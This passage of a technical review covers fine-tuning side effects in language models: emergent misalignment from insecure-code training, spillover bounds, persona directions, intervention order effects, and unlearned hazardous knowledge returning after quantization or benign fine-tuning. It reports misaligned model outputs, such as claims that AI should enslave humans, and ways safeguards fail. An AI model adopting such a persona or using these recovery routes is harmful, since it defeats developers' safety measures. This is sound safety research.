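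Safe LoRA performed poorly here too. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between a base and a chat model captures refusals but not necessarily resistance to sycophancy, which chat training may even weaken. O-LoRA, which learns the task and the alignment examples in orthogonal low-rank subspaces, also did poorly, so orthogonality between the updates was not enough, as with task vectors.

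The KL penalty has an advantage when the relevant directions are hard to estimate. It needs no choice of k and, like the output-change penalty on task vectors, accounts for nonlinear effects. But it covers only the examples supplied. In the sycophancy experiment, corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic, but corrections about more distant topics did not.

### What would reconcile the results

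The studies disagree less if they use "safety subspace" to mean different things. The strongest directions of V include everything chat training taught, such as following instructions and formatting answers, so we would expect maths training to use them too. Estimates based on activations on harmful prompts, gradients of safety examples or a reversion direction relate more closely to the behaviour the developer wants to protect. These narrower estimates give the best results for isolation.

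The choice of model and target also matters. Llama-2-7B showed some selectivity even in the alignment directions, while Llama-3.2-1B showed almost none. A subspace that protects refusals may do little against sycophancy. A fixed projector can work if it constrains activations exactly, but one built from gradients may need updating as the weights change.

A direct comparison would train the same model on the same mixture with each kind of projection, in both fixed and updated versions. It would also need random projections that shorten the update by the same amount, because a smaller update can look safer whatever its direction. If one projection reduced harmfulness more than these controls at equal task accuracy, the directions it removes would matter more for safety than for the task.

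## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects, and how much of it a linear model predicts

A developer who projects updates away from a safety subspace has to know in advance which behaviour is at risk, but fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change behaviour that nobody thought to protect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the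 rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call the effect "emergent misalignment".

In their controls, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. They conclude that the intent the data implies matters more than the code itself. Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The effect is therefore different from the loss of refusals described earlier. It also appeared in a base model with no safety training.

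In another experiment, the training data contained only number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. Numbers such as 666 and 911 therefore came up often, but the instruction was not in the data. GPT-4o became misaligned after this training too, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in a Python template.

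The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that GPT-4o's rate falls from 20% to 6% on a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance. In Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Presenting the same code as educational lowered the rate in GPT-4o, but it did not in Qwen, where the rate was 4.5% to 8.0%.

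Fine-tuning on harmless data can also have broad effects. Awasthi and colleagues cite earlier work on "weird generalization", in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names adopted a broader 19th-century persona and changed its answers to questions unrelated to birds.

### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues argue that a linear model predicts such effects, even though they look like a failure of linear reasoning because a small update on one topic changed answers on many others. They consider a model fine-tuned by gradient descent on a few examples with a squared-error loss, and ask how much its outputs must change on other inputs.

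Stack the Jacobians of the m training examples, taken at the starting weights, into one matrix J_S. Its rows span the fine-tuning tangent space. In a tangent model, gradient descent can only move the weights within this space, because every step is a combination of those rows. For the inputs on which behaviour should stay fixed, define

K = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]

so that vᵀKv is the mean squared change in those outputs, to first order, when the weights move by v. The tangent-space overlap γ is then given by

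γ² = min vᵀKv / ‖v‖², over all nonzero v in the fine-tuning tangent space

A large γ means that every direction open to training also changes the outputs that should stay fixed.

For a model that is linear in its weights, the proof takes four steps:

1. Let r be the list of changes that training must make to the outputs on its own examples. The update Δ then satisfies J_SΔ = r.
2. If σ is the largest singular value of J_S, an update can change these outputs by at most σ‖Δ‖. So ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r‖/σ.
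3. Gradient descent finds the shortest update that fits the examples, and this update lies in the fine-tuning tangent space.
4. The spillover, defined as half the mean squared change on the other inputs, is therefore ½ΔᵀKΔ ≥ ½γ²‖Δ‖² ≥ ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

In the two-weight model from the first section, the outputs were a and 0.6a + 0.8b. For an edit that raises the first output by 1, the tangent space contains only the direction (1, 0), so γ is 0.6, σ is 1 and the bound is 0.18, equal to the damage calculated in that section.

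The second step shows why keeping the weights close to their starting values does not prevent spillover. The edit requires moving the weights by at least ‖r‖/σ, which is enough to cause the damage. A penalty on movement can stop training before the edit is complete, but it does not necessarily change the directions in which the weights move.

Awasthi and colleagues call spillover "unavoidable", but this is true only for gradient descent on the new examples alone. In the two-weight model, the update (1, −0.75) makes the same edit with no spillover. Gradient descent does not find this update because the training data contains nothing about the second output.

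### The nonlinear theorem and its limits

For a nonlinear model, Awasthi and colleagues prove the same bound up to a constant factor. They bound two errors. First, the model's outputs differ from the tangent model's, with a mean squared difference of at most β²‖Δ‖⁴/3, the bound from the first section. Second, the gradients rotate during training, which adds a component to the update outside the original tangent space. Its length is at most a constant times ‖r‖², while the main part of the update is proportional to ‖r‖. For a small enough edit, the linear effect is larger than both errors.

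How small the edit must be depends on σ_min, the smallest singular value of J_S. One of the conditions has the form

‖r‖ ≤ c γ σ_min⁴ / (βσ³)

where c is a constant. Halving σ_min cuts this limit to a sixteenth, so training examples with nearly parallel gradients make the theorem much harder to apply.

The bound also weakens as the training set grows. Each new example can add a direction to the tangent space, and a minimum over a larger space can only stay the same or fall. Suppose the two-weight model has a second training example whose output is b and should remain at zero. Gradient descent still makes the update (1, 0), and the spillover is still 0.18. But the tangent space is now the whole plane, including the direction (0.8, −0.6), which leaves the protected output unchanged. The overlap γ is therefore zero, and the theorem no longer guarantees any spillover.

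The theorem does not apply to the insecure-code experiment if we count every output. It requires the rows of J_S to be linearly independent, so there can be no more outputs than weights. If each of the 6,000 answers had 300 tokens, training would involve 1.8 million predictions, each with a logit for perhaps 150,000 possible tokens. The total would be about 270 billion outputs, far more than the 32 billion weights of the Qwen model that Betley and colleagues also trained. The overlap may still explain the result, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

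Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network, and a single attention layer followed by a small MLP, all far smaller than any language model. They generated two groups of artificial inputs, each lying near a 6-dimensional subspace, and varied how many directions the subspaces shared. After pre-training on both groups, they changed the labels of 32 examples from one group, fine-tuned on them, and measured how much the outputs changed on the other group (the spillover). As the number of shared directions increased from zero to six, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. When they added a penalty on movement, the attention model's weights moved much less, but a large overlap still caused large spillover.

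In a further test, the second group had the same mean as the first but a larger variance, so its inputs lay farther from the training examples. Spillover grew with this distance. A linear model should behave this way, because the gradient of its output with respect to its weights is the input itself, so larger inputs have longer gradients. The result still refutes the intuition that distant inputs are safe from spillover.

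### When fine-tuning stays close to the tangent model

How far this argument reaches depends on whether fine-tuning stays near the tangent model. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the gap for training with a penalty of ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² on distance from the starting weights. Let r₀ be the initial error on the training data, L a limit on how fast the outputs change with the weights, and L′ a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes. After training time t, the weights have moved by at most

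2L‖r₀‖ (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

which never exceeds 2L‖r₀‖/λ. Without the penalty, the limit is 2L‖r₀‖t and grows indefinitely. The gap between the outputs of the two models is at most

2L²‖r₀‖ (4L′‖r₀‖/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The term with L′ comes from model nonlinearity, and a stronger penalty shrinks it. The "+ 1" remains even if L′ is zero and the model is exactly linear, because the proof compares a penalised model with a tangent model trained without the penalty. As λ grows, the penalised model stays closer to its starting point while the tangent model continues learning, so a strong penalty creates a gap between them. The bound also grows with t.

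The experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base. The first section gave results for a grammar task, where the gap shrank much less than the distance. The table shows the results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Gap to tangent model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
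| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

A weak penalty reduced the distance by 37% but increased the gap by 22%. Only the strongest penalties brought the gap below its unpenalised value, and λ = 50 reduced accuracy, including a drop from 79.7% to 74.6% on the grammar task. With a moderate penalty (λ = 10), accuracy on both tasks was within half a point of the unpenalised model's.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. They believe ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has a similar bias toward the starting weights, but they leave bounds for that case to future work and cite Malladi and colleagues' finding that linear behaviour does not always appear. Their bounds therefore do not cover an ordinary fine-tuning run on insecure code.

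### Shared directions in activations

Like a ROME edit, a gradient step on one layer's weight matrix moves the layer's output in the same direction for every input that overlaps with the training input, in proportion to the overlap. If the training examples all push in a similar direction because they teach the same kind of bad answer, linear reasoning also predicts that the model's internal activations on unrelated prompts will shift in that direction.

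*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in Qwen models with 32 billion weights. Narrow fine-tuning moved activations on training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. At the last prompt token, the shifts were more similar when the activations had overlapped more before training. A test prompt's activations before fine-tuning also predicted how harmless the answers would be afterwards, explaining 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts. At least half the variation is therefore unexplained, and the argument from one layer does not account for the other layers.

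Models trained on different harmful subjects also end up with similar internal changes. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar activation directions in independently fine-tuned misaligned models, and used them to suppress misaligned answers across models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) followed this up in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* with three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports advice. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads (the units within each attention layer) by how much each pushed activations toward a misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

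They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and, for comparison, did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

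The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. The example answers that defined the directions all came from the medical model, which may have made the three models look more alike. Nadaf found convergence in a larger model as well, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where the shifts in activations of three misaligned versions scored 0.90 on a measure of shared direction, compared with 0.11 for random updates of matched form.

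A developer can use such directions to predict side effects before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which are the differences between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it does not. Projecting the activation at the end of a prompt onto the vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply. To screen training data, the developer measures how far a sample's activations diverge from the base model's along the vector. Samples with large differences are likely to shift the trait, and a content filter based on a language model would miss some of them.

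These results show that misbehaviour often corresponds to a direction in activation space. Linearity in the weights is a separate property, because a highly nonlinear path through weight space could still end in a simple shift of activations. Nadaf's interventions illustrate the difference. Nadaf extracted a small subspace by comparing the original model's activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless with those on prompts that described the speaker as careful. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the extracted subspace to the original model's activations, with no training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But preventing the weight matrices from learning to write into the same subspace had no effect (26.6%, compared with 26.7%).

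This last result is compatible with a linear account, because later layers can already write into the subspace. A change anywhere in their input can therefore still move activations there, and a Jacobian of the whole model would include that route. The activation result also needs a caveat. Removing the subspace eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach as well, so the removal may have prevented the model from acting as any kind of bad adviser.

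### A fixed ratio between intended and unintended change

If overlap causes the side effect, training for longer or at a higher learning rate should increase the intended and unintended changes together. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), using five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, under many settings, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on other subjects.

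They converted each rate p to Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this probit scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 2.3% becomes −2. For each pair of subjects, the converted rates fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

For each of the 14 pairs in the main comparison, a single line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. For one pair, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

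A tangent model could produce such a line. Suppose an answer is unsafe when a score plus normally distributed noise is above zero, and training moves the weights a distance s along one direction. To first order, the average score rises by a·s on the trained subject and by b·s on the other. Eliminating s gives a straight line on the probit scale with slope b/a, however far the weights have moved. The line suggests that a single quantity drives the behaviour on both subjects, but it doesn't prove that the scores rise linearly with s, because rises of a·h(s) and b·h(s), for some curved function h, would give the same line.

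The effects of changing the training settings fit the overlap account well. For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay altered the slope for unsafe advice by at most 0.13. Stronger regularization mainly made the model learn less, both on the trained subject and on others. Changing which layers were trained had a larger effect. Training only the last three layers instead of the whole model lowered the slope for all ten pairs of subjects, by a median of 0.28. When the model was trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 if only the last three were. If the rate of unsafe advice started at 2.3% on both subjects and training raised the medical rate to 50%, these slopes would give do-it-yourself rates of about 23% and 10%.

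Awasthi and colleagues' theory leads us to expect this difference, because regularization limits how far the weights move, whereas the choice of layers changes which directions they can move in. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure gradients, and the choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which spread nearly one for one in every case.

### What the first training step predicts

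Nadaf tested a first-order forecast of how fine-tuning changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training data. For each question, Nadaf measured the margin, which is how much more probability the model gives to a fixed misaligned answer than to an aligned one. The forecast multiplies the gradient of this margin at the starting weights by the first training step. It correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in each question's margin at checkpoints up to 375 steps later, so it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between questions.

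The forecast did much worse at identifying dangerous training data. Insecure code pushed the margin toward misaligned answers slightly more than the same code presented as educational. But the cosine with the margin's gradient was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary harmless chat, so by this measure the chat was riskier. The forecast mostly captured that the margin shifts more easily on some questions than on others, whatever the training data.

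The margin is an imperfect guide to behaviour. In a later experiment, Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of bad data from four subjects and another on a matched mixture of harmless data. The log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by 128 with the bad data and by 115 with the harmless data, but the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the other. Fine-tuning can evidently make bad answers more probable, along with many other texts, without making the model give those answers often.

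A forecast from the first gradient can fail even if the tangent model is accurate, as shown in the discussion of curvature coupling. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code and compared the resulting models every ten training steps. With both datasets, the log-probabilities of misaligned choices changed rapidly at first. After about 40 steps they diverged, rising steadily with insecure code and levelling off or falling with secure code.

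A tangent model can show late divergence of this kind, even though the divergence looks nonlinear. Under a squared-error loss, gradient descent on a tangent model removes a constant fraction of the remaining error in each independent pattern at every step, and that fraction differs between patterns. Suppose the fraction is 10% for a pattern both datasets share, such as replying in code, and 0.5% for the pattern that separates them. After 40 steps, the model has learned about 98% of the shared pattern and 18% of the distinguishing one. After 400 steps, it has learned about 87% of the distinguishing pattern. The eventual difference would be almost undetectable after the first step.

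A sudden jump after a long plateau would be harder to explain this way, especially in a smooth measure such as log-probability. The rate of misaligned answers is a weaker test, for the same reason as AlphaEdit's sudden drop in scores. In Betley and colleagues' runs, the log-probabilities rose steadily during training on insecure code. Zhang and colleagues report that misalignment mostly increased smoothly as the training loss fell, although in some runs the loss dropped too quickly to tell.

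Another possible test of the linear model is to add separately trained updates. Nadaf trained one LoRA adapter on each of four subjects and added all four to the model. Three of the adapters each raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more on their own than the sum did. In a tangent model, the changes in logits would add exactly, but the changes in log-probability would not, because pushing the logits too far in one direction can make a particular answer less likely again. Comparing logits instead would show how much of the shortfall comes from model nonlinearity.

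### Orthogonality as the false premise

The evidence against orthogonality is stronger than the evidence against linearity. In Nadaf's measurements, a random direction had a cosine of about 0.000003 with the gradient of the misalignment margin, while the first fine-tuning step on any real text had a cosine near 0.02, over 6,000 times larger. An argument for isolation that assumed updates were random directions would therefore have failed, even in an exactly linear model. Whether a cosine of 0.02 has a small effect depends on the lengths of the gradients, as the first section showed.

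Increasing the similarity between two contexts also makes behaviour spread further between them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments in which a prefix gave the model a role, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". Before teaching a new behaviour under that prefix, the experimenters used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to respond under it as it would by default. With this extra step, the new behaviour spread more broadly in all nine conditions. When the behaviour was cheating on tasks to earn reward, a score of how narrow it remained fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points under the Competitor prefix. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the similarity themselves. However, they changed it in the model's responses and did not measure gradients.

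*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments on six synthetic tasks, in which misalignment spread further between subjects when the original model had learned the task well. The paper suggests that a well-learned task relies on computations shared across subjects, so changing them for one subject changes them for all. If so, teaching a model general skills in pre-training also creates the overlap that lets the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread.

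The direct test of linearity would be to train the tangent model of a language model on insecure code, then ask it the questions put to the fine-tuned model. If the tangent model gave misaligned answers about as often, and gave few after training on secure or educational code, linear reasoning would have predicted the effect. The mistake would then be assuming that code and unrelated questions use separate directions. If the tangent model learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers, the broad change would have to come from changes in the Jacobian during training. None of the studies described here includes this test.

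## Applying several interventions to one model

Each case so far involved one kind of change, but a developer may edit a model's facts, make it unlearn some data, fine-tune it for a customer and compress it before release. If the effects were additive, the order of these steps would not matter and the developer could test each one alone.

Adding fixed updates, such as task vectors, gives the same weights in any order. Order matters when an intervention computes its update from the current weights, because earlier interventions have changed them.

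### Two gradient steps in opposite orders

Suppose two objectives have gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂ at the starting weights θ. A step of size η on the first objective moves the weights to θ − ηg₁. The gradient of the second objective there is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so a step on the second objective ends at

θ₁₂ ≈ θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same expression with the labels swapped. Subtracting one from the other leaves

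θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ = η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂) + O(η³)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this for losses whose Hessians change smoothly. The first-order terms cancel, so shortening the step tenfold reduces the difference a hundredfold.

These are Hessians of losses, so order can matter even in a model that is linear in its weights. Let u₁ and u₂ be the gradients of two outputs in such a model, and r₁ and r₂ the amounts by which they fall short of their targets. With half the squared error as the loss, the difference becomes

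η²(u₁·u₂)(r₂u₁ − r₁u₂)

In the first section's two-weight model, the outputs are a and 0.6a + 0.8b. Training the first output from 0 to 1, and then the second, leaves them at 1.24 and 1. The opposite order leaves them at 1 and 1.24. In both cases, the objective trained last is met exactly and the other overshoots by 0.24. This order effect vanishes if the gradients are perpendicular, so overlap between them causes it here.

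Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of training on two datasets would give a lower loss on a third. The 1,020 trials used Llama-3.2-1B and trained only two matrices in the last layer. A prediction made once, from the second-order term at the starting weights, was right 93.0% of the time after one step per dataset, 81.5% after 20 steps and 65.3% after 50. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

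The prediction was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps with the AdamW optimizer. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) explains why the derivation doesn't carry over. AdamW uses a running average of past gradients, as momentum methods do. If each step keeps 90% of the old average, after two steps the first gradient has a total weight of 0.19 and the second 0.1. Swapping them changes the result by 0.09η(g₁ − g₂), which is first-order in η. In that paper, the variance between orderings grew roughly as η² with momentum or AdamW and as η⁴ with plain gradient descent. Separate interventions usually start with a fresh average, so this effect matters most for the order of data within one run.

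Small changes can still combine almost additively. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), small edits to Qwen-3-4B along the directions that separate two training orders had additive effects on the loss, with an average error of 4.3%.

### Editing, unlearning and compression in pairs

Real interventions are much larger than one gradient step. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested 417 combinations of ten methods, mainly on Llama-3 8B. Three of the methods edit facts, three make the model unlearn hazardous knowledge, and four compress the model. Of the compression methods, Wanda and SparseGPT prune the model by setting some weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ quantize it by rounding its weights to a small set of values.

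They applied each pair of interventions in both orders and reported, for each measure, the error in the better order and the gap between the two orders. The table converts these figures into edit success percentages, with the better order first. Pruning removed 25% of the weights, and quantization used 4 bits per weight. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

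| Combined with | Fine-tuning edits | MEMIT edits | LoRA edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 79 / 43 | 84 / 81 | 58 / 21 |
| AWQ | 99 / 95 | 93 / 92 | 100 / 92 |
| Wanda | 99 / 96 | 95 / 71 | 95 / 87 |
| SparseGPT | 99 / 96 | 91 / 87 | 86 / 85 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gradient difference | 99 / 32 | 93 / 53 | 100 / 44 |
| RMU | 100 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

The activation-based method RMU hardly interfered with editing in either order. Gradient difference interfered strongly in one order, presumably when it came second and overwrote the edits, as in the two-weight example. Order also affected how well it unlearned when combined with LoRA edits, with accuracy on hazardous questions at 30% in one order and 54% in the other. Gradient ascent had wrecked the model, so we can learn little from its figures about ordinary interference.

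No single order was best when compression was combined with editing or unlearning. Editing generally worked better after pruning or AWQ quantization, but with GPTQ it worked better before. Unlearning usually worked better before compression. With SparseGPT, gradient difference left accuracy on hazardous questions at 28% in the better order and 50% in the worse. The two orders differ in more than sequence, because when compression came first, Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to compress the model again after editing or unlearning.

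General ability scores did not reflect much of this. The order in which MEMIT and Wanda were applied made no difference to MMLU scores but changed edit success by 24 points. Tests on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B mostly showed similar patterns, except for combinations of editing and compression.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to fine-tuning after editing, in 254 configurations. Edits usually decayed, even though the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the edited facts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2-7B, LoRA training on common-sense questions cut edit success on zsRE from 93.2% to 50.5%. But full fine-tuning of GPT-J after 1,000 MEMIT edits only cut it from 99.1% to 98.7%, and the same procedure in GPT-2 XL raised it from 77.9% to 81.2%. One row of the published results is identical for two datasets,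 so individual figures deserve some caution.

AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit lost 35 points after LoRA training and MEMIT lost 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite AlphaEdit's null space because directions there do not affect the fine-tuning loss. But to first order, the loss has zero gradient along such directions, so training should not change the weights along them.

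A change in the keys seems a better explanation. AlphaEdit relies on directions in which keys have small components, and a small shift in a key can change those components by a large proportion. In the earlier example, the layer's key is (10, 1) and the edit uses only the second component. If fine-tuning an earlier layer changes the key to (10, 0.5), the key moves by about 5% of its length, but the edit loses half its effect. A change in the keys would also fit Cheng and colleagues' surprising finding that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. Overwriting cannot explain that result, because the edited weights stayed the same.

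*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts from pre-training. Freezing the edited layer helped edits survive, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' result. Training only layers far from the edit also helped. The paper suggests that edits are fragile because they are concentrated in a few layers, whereas pre-training spreads a fact over many.

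### Unlearned knowledge after rounding

Quantization can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning with methods that also try to preserve other knowledge. Rounding the models to 4 bits raised that average to 83%.

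The table shows their results for a model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. Recall measures how closely the model's continuations match the original text, and the last two columns measure knowledge of related material the model should retain. NPO treats the forget texts as rejected answers. The methods protect retained knowledge by training on the retain set or by adding a KL penalty.

| | Recall, full precision | Recall, 8 bits | Recall, 4 bits | Retained, full precision | Retained, 4 bits |
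|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, the model's retained knowledge was close to the quantized original's, even where unlearning had damaged it. The retrained model did not recall any more after rounding, so rounding only brings back knowledge that is still in the weights.

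Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. Rounding maps every weight between two boundaries to the same value, and the gap between boundaries is 16 times wider at 4 bits than at 8. If unlearning moves most weights too little to cross a boundary, the unlearned model closely resembles the original once both are quantized. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured this in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Unlearning moved the weights by an average of 0.00003, compared with a 4-bit step of about 0.27, and over 99.9% of them rounded to the same value before and after.

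That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose unlearning moves every weight by 1% of a rounding step, and the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries. Then 99% of them round to the same value, but the other 1% jump by a whole step, so the average movement is still 1% of a step. In a tangent model, the rounded update would on average have the same effect on every output as the unrounded one, and the rounding noise should largely cancel over billions of weights.

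Small updates alone therefore do not explain why the knowledge returns. One possible explanation is that a few extreme weights stretch the grid so far that most other weights sit in the middle of one interval, where almost none can cross a boundary. Another is that the model is too nonlinear for a linear approximation to hold after rounding. A typical rounding error is about 0.29 of a step, 29 times the update in this example, so the Jacobian at the rounded weights may differ from the one that unlearning relied on.

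In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) treat rounding as a perturbation in a Taylor expansion and attribute the return of forgotten knowledge after quantization to high curvature. In their plots, the loss on forgotten news articles changes much faster around the unlearned model than the loss on retained ones. High curvature explains why forgetting is fragile, but it doesn't explain as well why retained knowledge also returns to the level of the quantized original model. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error would help test whether curvature is enough. If it is, the noise should also bring back the forgotten knowledge.

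Smaller steps reduce the order effect derived above in proportion to the square of the step size, but they make an update more vulnerable to rounding. The low learning rates that developers use to protect retained knowledge therefore don't protect against rounding.

Larger or more concentrated updates survive quantization better, as the size explanation predicts. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. This cut 4-bit recall of the novels from 75.6 to 16.4 when they used gradient ascent with a KL penalty, but retained knowledge fell from 51.3 to 35.5. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the change in LoRA weights, which raised 4-bit utility on the same benchmark from 50.2 to 58.1 for NPO with retain training.

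A model that forgets well before rounding may not forget well afterwards. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods, and the one with the best forgetting score, 0.008, had the largest relative recovery after rounding to 4 bits. Its score rose about 19-fold, but only to about 0.15 because it started so low. By contrast, *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing internal representations, reports no consistent return of knowledge at 4 bits, though some general ability was lost.

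### Unlearned knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless text can have a similar effect. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) demonstrated this early, using public information loosely related to the forgotten material. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), fine-tuning on general web text restored performance on unlearned biology to about its original level, usually within 100 steps. So few steps could hardly have taught the model biology from scratch. The paper concludes that unlearning had trained the model not to output the knowledge but had not removed it.

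A linear model can predict this kind of return. Suppose the original model was at a minimum of the loss on ordinary text, and unlearning moved the weights away by Δ. The gradient of that loss is then HΔ, so training on ordinary text moves the weights back towards their original values. After training time t, the part of Δ along a direction with curvature λ has been multiplied by e^(−λt). At t = 0.3, about 95% of the displacement has gone if the curvature is 10, but only 3% if it is 0.1. Training can therefore undo forgetting that depends on high-curvature directions, even when the text contains none of the forgotten material. The Pythia-70M study described earlier found a similar loss of fine-tuned behaviour during further pre-training.

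On this account, general ability and forgotten knowledge should often return together, as they did in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025). Instruction tuning after unlearning restored both MMLU accuracy and knowledge of the forgotten news articles, even though the instruction data was unlikely to contain those articles.

Recovery also depends on the choice of text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that texts similar in sentence structure to the forgotten material have gradients closely aligned with it, and attributes much of the recovery to this similarity. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a related explanation based on the tangent kernel, in which training on a text can make forgotten answers more likely even if the text does not contain them. It covers only knowledge the model acquired in fine-tuning, such as TOFU's fictitious authors,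 not hazardous knowledge from pre-training.

Some unlearning is more robust to later fine-tuning. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models that were then fine-tuned on Wikipedia text still scored well below the original model on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions.

### Flattening the loss around the unlearned model

Several defences try to make forgetting survive any small change in the weights. Instead of raising only the forget loss L_f at the current weights, they raise its lowest value nearby:

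max over θ of min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ)

The inner minimum finds the change δ, of length at most ρ, that best restores the forgotten knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) does this while keeping the retain loss low throughout a neighbourhood of the weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that sharpness-aware minimization, the general technique behind this approach, made unlearned models significantly harder to retrain on forgotten material. The protection is designed for changes up to length ρ, but a long fine-tuning run can move the weights further.

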